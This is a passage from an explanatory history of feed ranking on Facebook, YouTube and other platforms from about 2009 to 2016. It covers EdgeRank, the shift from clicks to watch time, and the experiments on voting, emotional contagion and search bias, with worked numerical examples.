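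*Facebook Offers Real-Time, Highlight Reel News Feed for the Homepage* (Boulton, 2009) quotes the engineer Raylene Yung as saying that the choice of stories also depended on "how likely you are to interact with that story". This could mean that Facebook was already using a learned model to predict each user's behaviour. It could equally describe the affinity score in EdgeRank, since someone who often comments on her sister's posts is likely to comment on the next one. The announcements of October 2009 show that ranking became the default, but not that it used machine learning.

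Facebook appears to have switched to machine learning for News Feed ranking in early 2011. The evidence is a telephone interview that Lars Backstrom, the engineering manager for News Feed ranking, gave to MarTech in August 2013. According to the article, Facebook had stopped using the word EdgeRank about two and a half years earlier, when it began using a more complex algorithm based on machine learning. The reporter was paraphrasing a rough figure, so the date could be off by several months.

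Backstrom estimated that the model had as many as 100,000 weights, too many for people to set by hand. For each story, the model estimated how likely the user was to like it and how likely they were to hide it, and Facebook used these estimates to judge whether showing it would do more good than harm. Facebook also considered other people's reactions, so if it showed an update to 100 users and only a couple interacted with it, others might never see it. Those first users served much the same purpose as the visitors to whom Yahoo showed stories in rotation, although Facebook may not have chosen them at random. Backstrom was describing the 2013 model, and the 2011 version may have been simpler.

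In a tutorial on feed ranking, Piccardi and Saveski (2025) date Facebook's algorithmic feed to 2011. That is about right for the learned model, but Facebook was already ranking the feed before then. A researcher who treats 2010 as the last year before the algorithm would be comparing later feeds with another ranked feed, probably one whose weights engineers had largely set by hand.

### YouTube's recommendations

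YouTube's home page had personal recommendations well before 2011, but they relied more on counting than on training. Davidson, Liebald and colleagues (2010), in *The YouTube video recommendation system*, described a method much like Amazon's table of similar products. For each pair of videos, a program counts how often people watched both within a session, typically 24 hours. It then corrects this *co-visitation* count for popularity:

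score = times watched together ÷ (views of the first × views of the second)

Suppose people watched a guitar lesson together with a second lesson 50 times and with a pop hit 200 times. The second lesson has 500 views, and the hit has a million. The first lesson's own views affect both scores equally, so we can compare 50 ÷ 500, or 0.1, with 200 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.0002. The second lesson scores 500 times as high as the hit. With the square root in the Amazon-style formula, it would score only about 11 times as high, so YouTube's version lowers the scores of popular videos much more.

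To make recommendations for Ana, the program starts with *seed* videos that she has watched, liked or saved to a playlist, and collects the videos with the highest scores for each seed. It then collects the videos related to those videos, and can repeat this step to move further from the seeds. Without this step, someone who had watched one guitar lesson would get little except guitar lessons.

This produces far more candidates than the page can hold. The program ranks them by a weighted sum of signals. Some signals measure the video's general quality, such as its views and ratings, and others measure how well it matches Ana's viewing. The program then limits how many videos can come from the same seed or the same channel, so one evening of guitar lessons doesn't fill her home page.

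Davidson and colleagues reported that recommendations accounted for about 60% of all video clicks from YouTube's home page. People clicked on them at 207% of the rate for the Most Viewed list. These figures come from live use of the site, so they are better evidence of the recommendations' appeal than the earlier tests on old viewing records, but they don't measure how many extra videos people watched.

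Many people also reached videos without going through the home page. In *The impact of YouTube recommendation system on video views*, Zhou, Khemmarat and Gao (2010) used data collected from YouTube to show that search was the largest source of views in total, but the main source for most individual videos was the list of related videos shown next to the one being watched.

Both findings can be true because a few videos get most of the views. In a hypothetical set of ten videos, one is a hit with 700 views from search and 300 from related videos, and the other nine each have 5 views from search and 15 from related videos. Search provides 745 views in all and related videos 435, yet related videos are the main source for nine of the ten. In the same way, search brought in the most views on YouTube overall in 2010, even though an ordinary video got more of its views from the related list.

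Clicks were an important signal in YouTube's recommendations by 2011. YouTube describes a click as strong evidence that the viewer will be satisfied with a video, but gives no details of its 2011 model. Software designed to maximize clicks counts every opened video as a success, even if the title promises Wimbledon highlights and the video shows a fan talking about the match in a bedroom. YouTube says it learned in 2011 that people often clicked on videos they did not go on to watch, and it added watch time as a signal in 2012.

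## 2012 to 2014: watch time and predicted reactions become the targets

On 15 March 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos mainly by how likely people were to click and began ranking them by *watch time*, the minutes viewers spend watching. Views fell by about 20% in a day. Most of what outsiders know about the change comes from Cristos Goodrow, who had taken charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011. He described it three years later in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) and to Tandon, a reporter for Businessworld magazine. He was defending his own decision, but his accounts agree with each other and with what YouTube published at the time.

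### Why YouTube gave up on clicks

The click-maximising model of 2011 raised views sharply, and the engineers were pleased until they looked at everything a person watched in a single visit, or session. Some sessions with many views seemed to be the worst for the viewer. In Tandon's example, a user who wanted to see a boxing match clicked on four videos before reaching the real footage. The first had a thumbnail that falsely promised the fight.

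YouTube recorded several views by ranking other videos above the footage, when it would have recorded only one by putting the footage first. A model that learns from clicks will therefore learn to favour those other videos, though no engineer wants that, and people who make misleading videos will earn advertising money from them.

Suppose Ana searches for the same fight and YouTube can put either of two videos at the top. The figures are invented.

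| | Video A: a man describes the knockout | Video B: footage of the fight |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 20% | 8% |
| Average minutes watched after a click | 0.5 | 6 |
| Clicks per 1,000 showings | 200 | 80 |
| Minutes watched per 1,000 showings | 100 | 480 |

The expected watch time from one showing is the chance of a click multiplied by the average minutes watched after a click. It is 0.1 minutes for A and 0.48 for B, so B ranks first by expected watch time even though A ranks first by clicks. Replacing A with B loses more than half the clicks but gives nearly five times as many minutes. Views on the whole site fell much less than in this example, presumably because the two rankings often agree.

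YouTube explained the new target to video makers in a 2012 post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. Its suggestions now favoured videos that increased a viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on whatever they watched next. Suppose a third video, C, is a long documentary about boxing, with a 5% chance of a click and an average of 12 minutes watched. If only time spent on the video itself counts, C beats B by 0.6 expected minutes to 0.48. But if people watch one more minute of other videos after C and eight more after B, the totals are 0.05 × 13 = 0.65 for C and 0.08 × 14 = 1.12 for B, so B ranks first.

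The post gives no formula. A real one would have to account for what viewers would have watched anyway. People who click on A also go on to watch other videos, because they are still looking for the fight, and without that correction A would get credit for minutes it only delayed.

### Fewer views, more minutes

Goodrow told Business Insider that he alternated between pride and panic until the data showed that as many people as before were visiting the site and that watch time was rising. He told Tandon that the increase was the second largest YouTube had seen, after the one that followed its move to Google's search system. Most of the videos with misleading titles and thumbnails began to disappear.

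Business Insider also cites a figure from AdWeek, a trade magazine, that average watch time reached four minutes by May 2012, up from one minute a year earlier. If total viewing time had stayed the same, the 20% fall in views would have raised the average only from 1 minute to 1.25. An increase in total viewing time would have to account for the rest. The AdWeek figure is poor evidence of how much the new target achieved, because the comparison includes ten months before the switch.

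The switch also makes YouTube's view counts hard to compare over time. A researcher using views to measure attention would find a sharp drop in March 2012, even though people were watching more.

Some video makers lost much of their income. Popular channels and videos that people watched to the end held up, but other video makers called YouTube to say that something on the site was broken. Goodrow remembered one man who had quit his job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading. The man said he would have to go back to work because he could no longer pay his mortgage.

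Other creators tried to work out what the new ranking rewarded. Some shortened their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one, and some lengthened them to gain more watch time. YouTube's post advised against both. Finishing a short video adds little watch time, and viewers abandon a comedy sketch that drags on. Changing the target for everyone also changed which videos were worth making, and an A/B test before the launch would have missed this effect.

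YouTube also had a financial reason for the change. Business Insider noted that longer viewing leaves room for more advertisements, and YouTube told video makers in its post that more watching meant more revenue for them.

### A billion hours a day

In the autumn of 2012 Salar Kamangar, then YouTube's chief executive, and his deputies made watch time a company-wide target. According to The Information, a technology news site, they aimed to raise total viewing roughly tenfold, to a billion hours a day, by the end of 2016. That would be about a fifth of the time people spent watching television. Managers told employees that the target mattered more than any other measure, including revenue, and would guide every major decision.

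Watch time was now both a company goal and a quantity in the ranking software. A company can pursue more hours of viewing without changing its ranking, for example by improving its phone app or attracting new users. Goodrow credited the growth in viewing around 2015 to recommendations and a better home page. He pointed out that nearly three times as many people were starting from a video on the home page as a year earlier, and that people who come directly to YouTube tend to watch a lot more. But keen viewers are also the most likely to open YouTube without a particular video in mind, so their longer viewing does not show how much the home page added.

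### How Facebook scored a story in 2013

Facebook's model predicted users' reactions to stories. In the August 2013 interview in which he also dated the switch to machine learning, Lars Backstrom told MarTech that there were typically 1,500 candidate stories per visit. Scientific American gave that number for a whole day.

Facebook still used the three parts of EdgeRank but divided them much more finely. Under EdgeRank, as Facebook had outlined it, if photos counted twice as much as links, they did so no matter which friend posted them. By 2013 Facebook also considered which types of post a user responded to from each friend. If Ana always likes her sister's photos but ignores the articles her sister shares, and reads every article a colleague shares, the software can rank the sister's photos and the colleague's articles above the sister's articles.

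Such combinations help explain Backstrom's estimate of up to 100,000 weights. Facebook did not publish a breakdown, but one weight for every combination of 50 levels of closeness, 20 post types, 20 age bands and 5 kinds of device would make 100,000.

Facebook also used information from outside the feed, such as the ads a user clicked on and the profiles they looked at, although separate software chose the ads. It considered whether the user had labelled someone a close friend or an acquaintance. It also considered the user's phone, and showed more text to people with slow connections.

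Facebook weighed the predicted chance of a like against the predicted chance of a hide. A simple version of that calculation is

score = (value of a like × probability of a like) − (cost of a hide × probability of a hide)

Backstrom gave no values, so the ones below are invented, with a like worth 1. Ana could see a holiday photo from her cousin or a picture from a page that asks people to press like if they love puppies.

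| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a hide | Score if a hide costs 1 | Score if a hide costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cousin's photo | 12% | 0.2% | 0.118 | 0.10 |
| Puppy picture | 15% | 2% | 0.13 | −0.05 |

The puppy post comes first if a hide cancels out one like, but if a hide cancels out ten, the post's score is negative and Facebook is better off leaving it out. The model's predictions are the same in both columns. Hides are rare, so they have little influence unless someone gives each one a large weight, and engineers cannot work out from past clicks how many likes make up for one annoyed user.

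Facebook had announced two further changes the week before the interview. *Story Bumping* can move older posts back near the top of the feed if the user has not seen them and other people are still reacting to them. Suppose Ana reads 50 stories at breakfast and stops just before her friend's engagement announcement. By lunchtime, time decay would have pushed the announcement below newer, less interesting posts. Story Bumping can return it near the top because she missed it and friends are still commenting.

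*Last Actor* gives extra weight to the user's 50 most recent interactions. If Ana looks through her cousin's photos in the morning, the cousin's posts rise in her feed, and the effect declines once she has interacted with 50 other things. That could take a heavy user an hour and an occasional user several weeks.

Story Bumping moved the feed further from time order, while Last Actor made it respond faster to what the user had just done.

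### Correcting the targets

Facebook's model could predict likes well and still produce a feed that people found irritating, so the company kept adding other evidence. MarTech's *Facebook's News Feed Algorithm*, a guide to two years of changes, starts in August 2013, when Facebook asked users about the quality of posts, such as whether they trusted the source, would recommend the post to friends, or thought it was an attempt to game the feed. Facebook trained a model on the answers and built the results into the ranking, so a survey of a limited number of people could affect posts that nobody had rated.

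In April 2014 Facebook reduced the reach of pages that asked for likes, comments and shares. Such requests worked because the ranking counted a like as a sign of interest, whatever the reason for it. In August Facebook acted against *click-bait*, headlines that withhold the point of a story to make people click. It began to measure how long people stayed away from Facebook after clicking a link, and how many liked or commented on the story when they came back. If most people returned within seconds, the article probably offered less than the headline suggested.

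Facebook's diagnosis was much the same as YouTube's in 2012, except that Facebook now gave credit for time people spent on other sites. A company trying only to increase time on its own pages would have done this only if it expected satisfied readers to come back more often.

In June 2015 Facebook began using *dwell time*, the time a user spends on a post in the feed, to rank posts. Its research had found that people do not always like, comment on or share posts that mean something to them. For example, someone might read a friend's account of a bereavement slowly without responding to it. Facebook said it did not expect the change to affect the reach of pages much.

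A small group of Facebook users hid almost every story they saw, even ones they had just liked or commented on, apparently to clear the list, so in July 2015 Facebook began treating their hides as a weaker sign of dislike. The same month it let users choose up to 30 friends and pages whose posts would always appear first, a rare case of people telling the software directly what they wanted.

Other changes were less obviously for users' benefit. In November 2014 Facebook warned pages that it would show fewer of their promotional posts, which MarTech interpreted as telling pages to buy advertisements. Users may well have disliked the promotional posts, but Facebook stood to gain advertising revenue whether or not they did.

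YouTube eventually used surveys to correct watch time. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos they rate four or five as *valued watch time*. Suppose 100 people watch each of two videos for 30 minutes, giving both videos 3,000 minutes of watch time. If 80 viewers would give the first video four or more stars and only 20 would do so for the second, the first earns 2,400 minutes of valued watch time and the second earns 600. Most viewers never answer a survey, so YouTube trains a model to predict their ratings and checks it against survey answers held out of the training data.

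The correction appears to have come in 2016. A YouTube spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw (*YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, 2019) that the company changed its recommendation software that year to focus on satisfaction, which it judged partly by surveys, likes and shares. For about four years before that, watch time seems to have been the main criterion, though never the only one, since YouTube had kept racy and violent videos out of its recommendations from 2011.

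### Time targets in court

Lawsuits over harm to young users have since revealed some internal targets. In early 2026 a Los Angeles jury heard a 20-year-old Californian's case against YouTube and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and said the two services had addicted her and damaged her mental health.

Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury a 2015 email in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set time targets. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, gives the goal as a 12% increase in users' time in 2016. Attorney General Lynn Fitch (2024), summarizing Mississippi's own suit against Meta, also quotes a December 2015 list of goals from Zuckerberg, but gives the 12% as an increase over three years. Maryland Matters' *Meta admits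 it does ‘very little’*, reporting on a complaint against the company, also gives three years and adds a 10% target for Instagram between 2016 and 2021.

The discrepancy is large, because 12% over three years is less than 4% a year. Three years seems more likely, since both accounts based on written complaints give that period, though they may draw on the same passage.

Some targets were specific to young people. Fitch quotes a November 2016 statement that the overall goal remained total time spent by teenagers, and that Instagram was focusing on US teenagers. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reports that another document shown at the trial included a goal to increase the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, which requires users to be at least 13. Zuckerberg said he did not remember the context of an email from more than ten years ago.

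*Zuckerberg on the stand amid claims Meta failed to protect kids online* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports Zuckerberg's testimony that the company had once had goals for time spent but had deliberately moved away from them to focus on usefulness. Lanier contrasted the documents with Zuckerberg's earlier statement to Congress that Instagram's staff had no goals for increasing time. The testimony and the earlier statement could both be true if the goals had ended before he spoke to Congress. Instagram's five-year target was supposed to run until 2021, but the company could have abandoned it after one year.

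Lanier also questioned Goodrow about the billion hours. Dinzeo (2026), in *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*, dates that goal to 2013, while The Information reports that executives set it in autumn 2012. According to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026), Goodrow told the jury that "YouTube is not designed to maximise time" and that its purpose was to give people value. This is hard to accept as a description of YouTube in 2012. The company said in a post that year that its suggestions favoured videos that increased viewing time, and its executives then put watch time above revenue. Goodrow's statement better fits the later system, which included surveys and prompts to take a break.

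The jury decided against YouTube, and Huamani (2026), in *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform*, reported the company's appeal in July. The documents are good evidence of what managers wanted, but they do not show how many minutes the ranking added. Nor does a target for total time show how much weight engineers gave to time in the formula for each post.

### Whether time spent measures value

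Goodrow and Zuckerberg defended time targets in much the same way. Goodrow told Tandon that people's time is precious to them, so if they spend more of it on YouTube, YouTube must be giving them more value. Zuckerberg called it a "basic assumption" that people use something more if it is valuable to them.

This is a convincing argument for measuring watch time instead of clicks. A misleading thumbnail can get almost anyone to click, but it rarely keeps them watching for ten minutes. A person who spends an evening on YouTube also gives up other ways to spend it, while a click takes almost no time.

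But Zuckerberg assumed that value leads to use, and the defence needs the reverse, that more use shows more value. Lanier asked him whether people also tend to use something more if it is addictive. Zuckerberg answered that he wasn't sure what to say to that and did not think it applied. It does apply to the measurement, because if both value and compulsion increase the time people spend, a company cannot tell from an increase in time which of them it has produced.

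The rise in watch time after March 2012 is not useful evidence either, because YouTube had just built a system to raise it. Visitor numbers are slightly better evidence, since YouTube had not designed the ranking to raise them directly. They held steady in the short run, so the change neither drove people away nor immediately brought more in.

Goodrow himself gave a counterexample in YouTube's 2021 account of its recommendations, writing that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. Those hours counted in full towards the target. YouTube introduced valued watch time because it did not want viewers to regret time spent this way.

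Watch time also undervalues videos that save people time. A two-minute clip that shows Ana how to stop a tap dripping may be worth more to her than a rambling ten-minute one. Counting the whole session does not solve this, because the useful clip ends her session if she leaves YouTube to fix the tap.

The problem is partly that watch time can be measured over too short a period. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with not demoting them. The ranking had apparently been choosing videos that kept people watching at the time but led them to watch slightly less later. This gives the defenders of watch time some support, because it suggests that watch time over months reflects people's preferences better than watch time in one sitting. However, the effect is small, and YouTube published it without a margin of error.

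Surveys also have faults. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford University, told Bergen and Shaw that loyal audiences approve of almost anything from the channels they follow. She found more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes on recent videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy. Other viewers organise campaigns of dislikes and bad ratings against a video. And a viewer may be sincerely satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so even an honest rating measures only how much that viewer valued the video.

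Ratings can still show how far watch time and satisfaction diverge. The most useful figure would be the share of all watch time that viewers rate at four or five stars, but YouTube's account omits it. If that share were 90%, watch time would be a reasonable substitute for satisfaction in most cases. If it were 50%, half the hours counted towards the billion would have gone to videos that viewers did not rate highly.

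## What experiments had found by 2015 about the power of ordering

By 2015 Facebook and YouTube had years of private results from testing changes to their rankings. Outsiders had only a few published studies, some of which didn't change the order of items at all. One of the most useful was an experiment with songs, done before News Feed launched.

### Songs listed by popularity

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) described a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight "worlds". Each world kept its own count of downloads, starting from zero, and showed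 it to later visitors in that world. This let the researchers compare how the same songs fared in eight separate runs.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first run, every visitor saw the songs in a random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw them in a column with the most downloaded song at the top, while the independent group saw a column in random order.

In both runs, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and this inequality was greater in the second run. Success also became harder to predict. The researchers measured this by averaging the differences in each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. If a song gets 2% of downloads in one world, 4% in another and 9% in a third, the differences are 2, 5 and 7 points, and their average is 4.7. Differences between worlds were larger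 than those between random halves of the independent group. The songs that the independent group liked best rarely did badly, and the ones it liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

A likely explanation is that the first few downloads were due to chance and the counts then led more people to try the same songs. At least half the visitors listened to no more than one song, so probably few got far down the column. Early likes and comments could have had a similar effect in Facebook's feed.

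The comparison within each run is sound because chance alone decided who saw the counts. Comparing the two runs should show what sorting adds to the effect of the counts, but this comparison is weaker because the second run also had a different page layout, and 74% of its participants were female, against 36% in the first. Salganik and colleagues did not think the change in recruitment had much effect on their findings. The experiments were also limited because everyone in a world saw the same popularity list. A personalised ranking could spread attention more widely, as Netflix's improvements did.

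### Getting people to vote

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook put a message about voting at the top of the feed for about 60 million American adults. It had a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of the users who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had. About 611,000 randomly chosen users saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The experiment tested the message, not the order of the posts below it. Its results, published in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012), are still relevant to ranking because they show how much a tiny effect can add up to when a feed reaches so many people.

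The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with pictures than among people who saw no message. The standard error was 0.17, so the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.06 to 0.72 points. People who saw the message without pictures voted at the same rate as those who saw no message.

Bond and colleagues also looked for effects on friends. For each close friend who saw the message with pictures, a user was about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote, and the average user had about ten close friends. They estimated that the message produced 340,000 extra votes, 60,000 directly and 280,000 through close friends. Most of the total depends on the effect on friends, which is only a little larger than chance could produce. When the researchers ran simulations that shuffled the messages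 among users to remove any real effect, 95% of the results for close friends fell between −0.18 and 0.17 points.

George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Nextgov's *Can Facebook's 'I Voted' Button Really Skew an Election?* (2014) paraphrases the Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain as saying that a Facebook button could have altered that election. The button would have had to bring out more of one side's voters than the other's. Facebook told the journalist Micah Sifry that it distributed its 2012 voting button at random. Sifry's article, Mother Jones' *Facebook Wants You to Vote Today* (2014), points out that Facebook's users were disproportionately young, urban and female, so even a button shown to everyone probably brought out more Democrats.

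Sifry also reported an experiment that did change the order of the feed. In the three months before the 2012 election, Solomon Messing, a data scientist at Facebook, moved news stories that friends had shared towards the top of the feed for 1.9 million users. Sifry got his information from public talks by Messing's colleague Lada Adamic. Her chart showed that the share of occasional users who said they had voted rose from 64% to more than 67%. After Sifry asked about the study, Facebook took down a video of one of the talks and said it was protecting the findings so that Messing could publish them in an academic journal.

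The study had not yet appeared in a journal, but Messing had described it in his Stanford dissertation, *Friends that matter* (2013). Its abstract states that the extra political content increased turnout, but does not mention that the turnout figures came from users' own reports. A version of the chapter, *Social News and Civic Engagement*, gives the details and is much more cautious.

From 26 August 2012, Facebook slightly boosted friends' posts with links to news sites in the feeds of 1.12 million randomly chosen users. Another 560,000 users kept the normal feed. Normally, links to stories about public affairs appeared at about position 12 on average, compared with position 3.5 for other posts. The boost put 40% more of these stories in the top three positions. After the election, Facebook invited most of the users to take a survey, and 1% of those invited responded. Of the respondents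 with boosted feeds, 70.9% said they had voted, compared with 68.9% of those with normal feeds.

If the boost had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 40. That is fairly weak evidence, because the survey also asked about political interest, policies, knowledge and candidates, and the more outcomes researchers examine, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance. People also don't always report their voting accurately. In Bond and colleagues' experiment, adding friends' pictures to the message raised clicks on "I Voted" by 2.08 points but recorded turnout by only 0.39. Some or all of Messing's two-point increase could likewise be a change in what people reported rather than in whether they voted. He called his evidence "highly preliminary" and warned that the real effect might be much smaller.

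Messing also found that people who supported neither main party gave slightly more liberal answers about policy if they had the boosted feed, by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 5. These users saw more political stories from liberal friends than from conservative ones, although the boost did not favour liberal stories. If the finding is right, a politically neutral change to the ranking formula can move opinion in one direction, depending on what people's friends share. The boost had no significant effect on political knowledge, belief in false claims, or feelings about Barack Obama and Mitt Romney.

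### Emotional posts and consent

For one week in January 2012, Facebook tested whether the emotions in a feed affect what its users write. It withheld some posts containing positive words from one group of randomly selected users, and some posts containing negative words from another. Each time a feed loaded, the software left out each of these posts with a probability between 10% and 90%, which was fixed for each user. The posts remained on friends' own pages and could appear in the feed on a later visit. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, analysed posts by 689,003 people. For someone who reads only the top of a feed, withholding a post has much the same effect as ranking it very low.

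The control groups also lost posts. Since 46.8% of all posts contained a positive word, withholding a tenth of those removed 4.68% of the feed. The matching control group lost 4.68% of its posts at random, so the comparison measured the effect of losing positive posts rather than the effect of a shorter feed.

The researchers counted the positive and negative words in what each person then wrote. The table shows the changes relative to the control groups.

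| Posts withheld | Positive words per 10,000 | Negative words per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −10 | +4 |
| Negative | +6 | −7 |

Posts in the study averaged about 40 words, so the largest effect amounts to one fewer positive word in every 25 posts. This was about a fiftieth of the standard deviation across people. People whose feeds lost positive posts also wrote about 3% fewer words.

The results are poor evidence about moods. The software counted words, so it would score "I am not happy" as positive. People may also have adjusted their tone to the posts around them without feeling any different. Kramer and colleagues argued that imitation alone could not explain the results, because withholding negative posts led people to write more positive words as well as fewer negative ones. But people who match the overall tone of their feed would do both.

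They also argued that small effects matter at Facebook's scale, where even the smallest effect they found would have changed hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. This argument works better for votes, because they are added into a single result that a few hundred can decide. Thousands of people each writing one fewer cheerful word is not equivalent to one person becoming very unhappy. The total could still matter if a few vulnerable users reacted much more strongly than average, but the averages cannot show whether any did.

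The public objected mainly to the lack of consent, since Facebook had not told users about the experiment or let them opt out. The researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they joined. Cornell University, where two of them worked or studied, decided that its rules on human research did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. Mother Jones reports that Hancock needed police protection after the paper came out.

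Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that had published the paper, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US rules on consent. The journal's editors had thought it appropriate to publish the paper, but Verma was concerned that Facebook's methods might not have fully met the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. Facebook's defenders could reply that the company routinely tested changes to the feed, and that this test was unusual mainly because researchers published it. Critics could answer that routine testing without consent makes the problem larger.

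### Ranking, clicks and opposing political views

Many people worried that ranking would hide political views that users disliked. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, compared the effect of ranking with that of users' own behaviour. They followed the news that reached 10.1 million American users through three stages: what friends shared, what appeared in the feed, and what the user clicked. They analysed records without changing anyone's feed, so the study was not an experiment.

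According to a summary from the journal *Science*, friends shared much less news from sources on the opposing political side, ranking reduced what remained by roughly 15%, and users then clicked on 70% less of it. These figures are rough, partly because the summary does not make clear what the 70% is relative to. The paper's abstract gives no percentages and concludes that individuals' choices limited exposure to opposing views more than ranking did. Averages across all users cannot show whether this held for liberals and conservatives separately.

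The study covered only users who had declared their political affiliation on Facebook. These users may have more like-minded friends than others do, or respond differently to opposing views, so the relative effects of ranking and users' own choices could be different for everyone else.

Comparing ranking with choice is questionable because each affects the other. Facebook's model learned from past behaviour, so a user who had often ignored conservative articles would see fewer of them, and the study would count the loss as an effect of ranking. Ranking also affects choice. Messing's chapter shows that users clicked on political stories in first place nearly twice as often as on stories that got no higher than fourth, and position, rather than the stories' appeal, probably caused at least some of that difference. If ranking moved an opposing article from first place to fourth and a user then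 missed it, the study would count the failure to click as the user's choice.

All three researchers had ties to Facebook. In *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015), on the company's research site, Bakshy and colleagues wrote that their research to date ran counter to fears of "filter bubbles", in which software shows people only views they like. Their results suggest that ranking left most opposing content in the feed, but they don't show that the content it removed was unimportant, or that users would have chosen to remove it if they had known.

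### Search results and undecided voters

Much larger effects appeared in experiments with search results. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, reported five randomised experiments on 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. They ranked search results to favour one candidate, which shifted participants' preferences by 20% or more, and by much more in some demographic groups. They could also disguise the bias so that participants showed no awareness of it.

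Epstein and Robertson then considered how close an election would have to be for such a bias to decide it. Suppose 10% of voters are undecided and four-fifths of them use the same search engine, so that its search results reach 8% of the electorate. An even split gives each candidate 4%. If the biased order gives one candidate 20% more supporters in this group, that candidate's share rises to 4.8% and the other's drops to 3.2%. The gap between them changes by 1.6 points, enough to reverse a close result.

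This calculation assumes that the effect in an experiment lasts until polling day. A real undecided voter also hears from friends, television and both campaigns, and may search for the candidates many times or never. The opposing campaign could notice the biased results and complain. The experiments tested what a biased search engine could do, and provided no evidence that Google was biasing its results.

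Publicity for the study often blurred these distinctions. Addady (2015), in *Researchers claim that Google could ‘rig the 2016 election’*, wrote that the researchers had concluded that Google could rig the vote. The computer scientist Katharina Zweig noted in *Watching the watchers* that the paper's abstract gave a figure of 20%, while in articles and interviews Epstein cited up to 80% for some groups. The largest effect in any group is a poor guide to the effect on voters in general, especially since small groups can show large effects by chance. Epstein later claimed in ProMarket that Google had probably been determining the outcomes of more than 25% of the world's national elections. Supporting that claim would require evidence about which results Google showed and how voters responded to them.

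### Seeing, choosing and believing in 2015

By 2015, experiments gave good reason to be confident that the order of a feed changes what people see. In Messing's experiment, a slight boost in the ranking put 40% more political stories at the top of the feed.

Good evidence also showed that what people see affects what they choose, at least when they know little about the options. Visitors to the music site had never heard the songs, so other people's downloads were among the few clues they had. This evidence did not show that order would matter as much to someone choosing between a sister's photo and a stranger's.

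The findings on beliefs ranged from a fraction of a point on Messing's policy scale to Epstein and Robertson's shift of 20% or more. Both could be right, because the experiments tested different situations. Messing added a few stories to people's feeds during a presidential campaign, while Epstein and Robertson controlled the search results that undecided participants used and measured their preferences within the experiment. Ordering plausibly changes opinions most when people have few other sources and have not yet made up their minds, but nobody had tested this by varying both conditions in one experiment.

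None of these studies compared a ranked feed with a chronological one. The control groups in Facebook's news and emotion experiments also had machine-ranked feeds, so the small differences reflect the effect of adjusting a ranking system, not of having one. Until the 2020s, researchers published no large experiments that switched off ranking for whole feeds.

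## 2015 to 2016: neural networks arrive, and Twitter and Instagram stop being chronological

While researchers were publishing tests of small changes to feeds, the companies made larger changes. YouTube rebuilt its recommender system around neural networks in 2015. In 2016, Twitter and Instagram, two of the largest services that still showed posts in chronological order, began to rank them.

### The models YouTube already had

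At YouTube, neural networks replaced Sibyl, a machine learning system that Google had started building several years earlier to recommend videos and later also used for advertising and spam. BigDATAwire's *Inside Sibyl, Google's Massively Parallel Machine Learning Platform* (2014) reports a talk by Tushar Chandra, one of the engineers in charge. Each training example recorded one page as a user had seen it, the recommendations on it, and whether the user had chosen any of them. Sibyl started with a rough model and improved it with each pass through the examples. Google was usually satisfied with the model after 10 to 50 passes.

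*Sibyl*, a set of slides by Canini, Chandra and colleagues, lists four Google products without naming them. The largest Sibyl model had 2.2 billion possible features, of which 372 million ended up with nonzero weights. By comparison, Facebook estimated up to 100,000 weights for its own feed in 2013.

Chandra said that more people soon chose videos through the recommended list beside the player than through search or links from friends. In 2010 search was still the largest source of views. He gave no figures or date, so his remark shows only that, if he was right, recommendations had overtaken search by the middle of 2014.

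YouTube also used matrix factorisation, the method from the Netflix Prize, to pick videos that might suit a user. Jim McFadden, the technical lead for YouTube's recommendations, said YouTube moved to methods from Google Brain, Google's neural-network research group, in 2015. He said the older software was good at finding another video just like the last one, while the new software could also find comedians similar to a viewer's favourite but not the same.

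### From millions of videos to a few hundred

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by the Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin, describes the new system. A *neural network* passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit in YouTube's network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. Training adjusts the weights, as in earlier models. The layers let the network learn combinations of inputs. For example, Ana may like long films on her television and short clips on her phone. A plain weighted sum cannot represent this preference unless an engineer adds a separate weight for each pairing of length and device.

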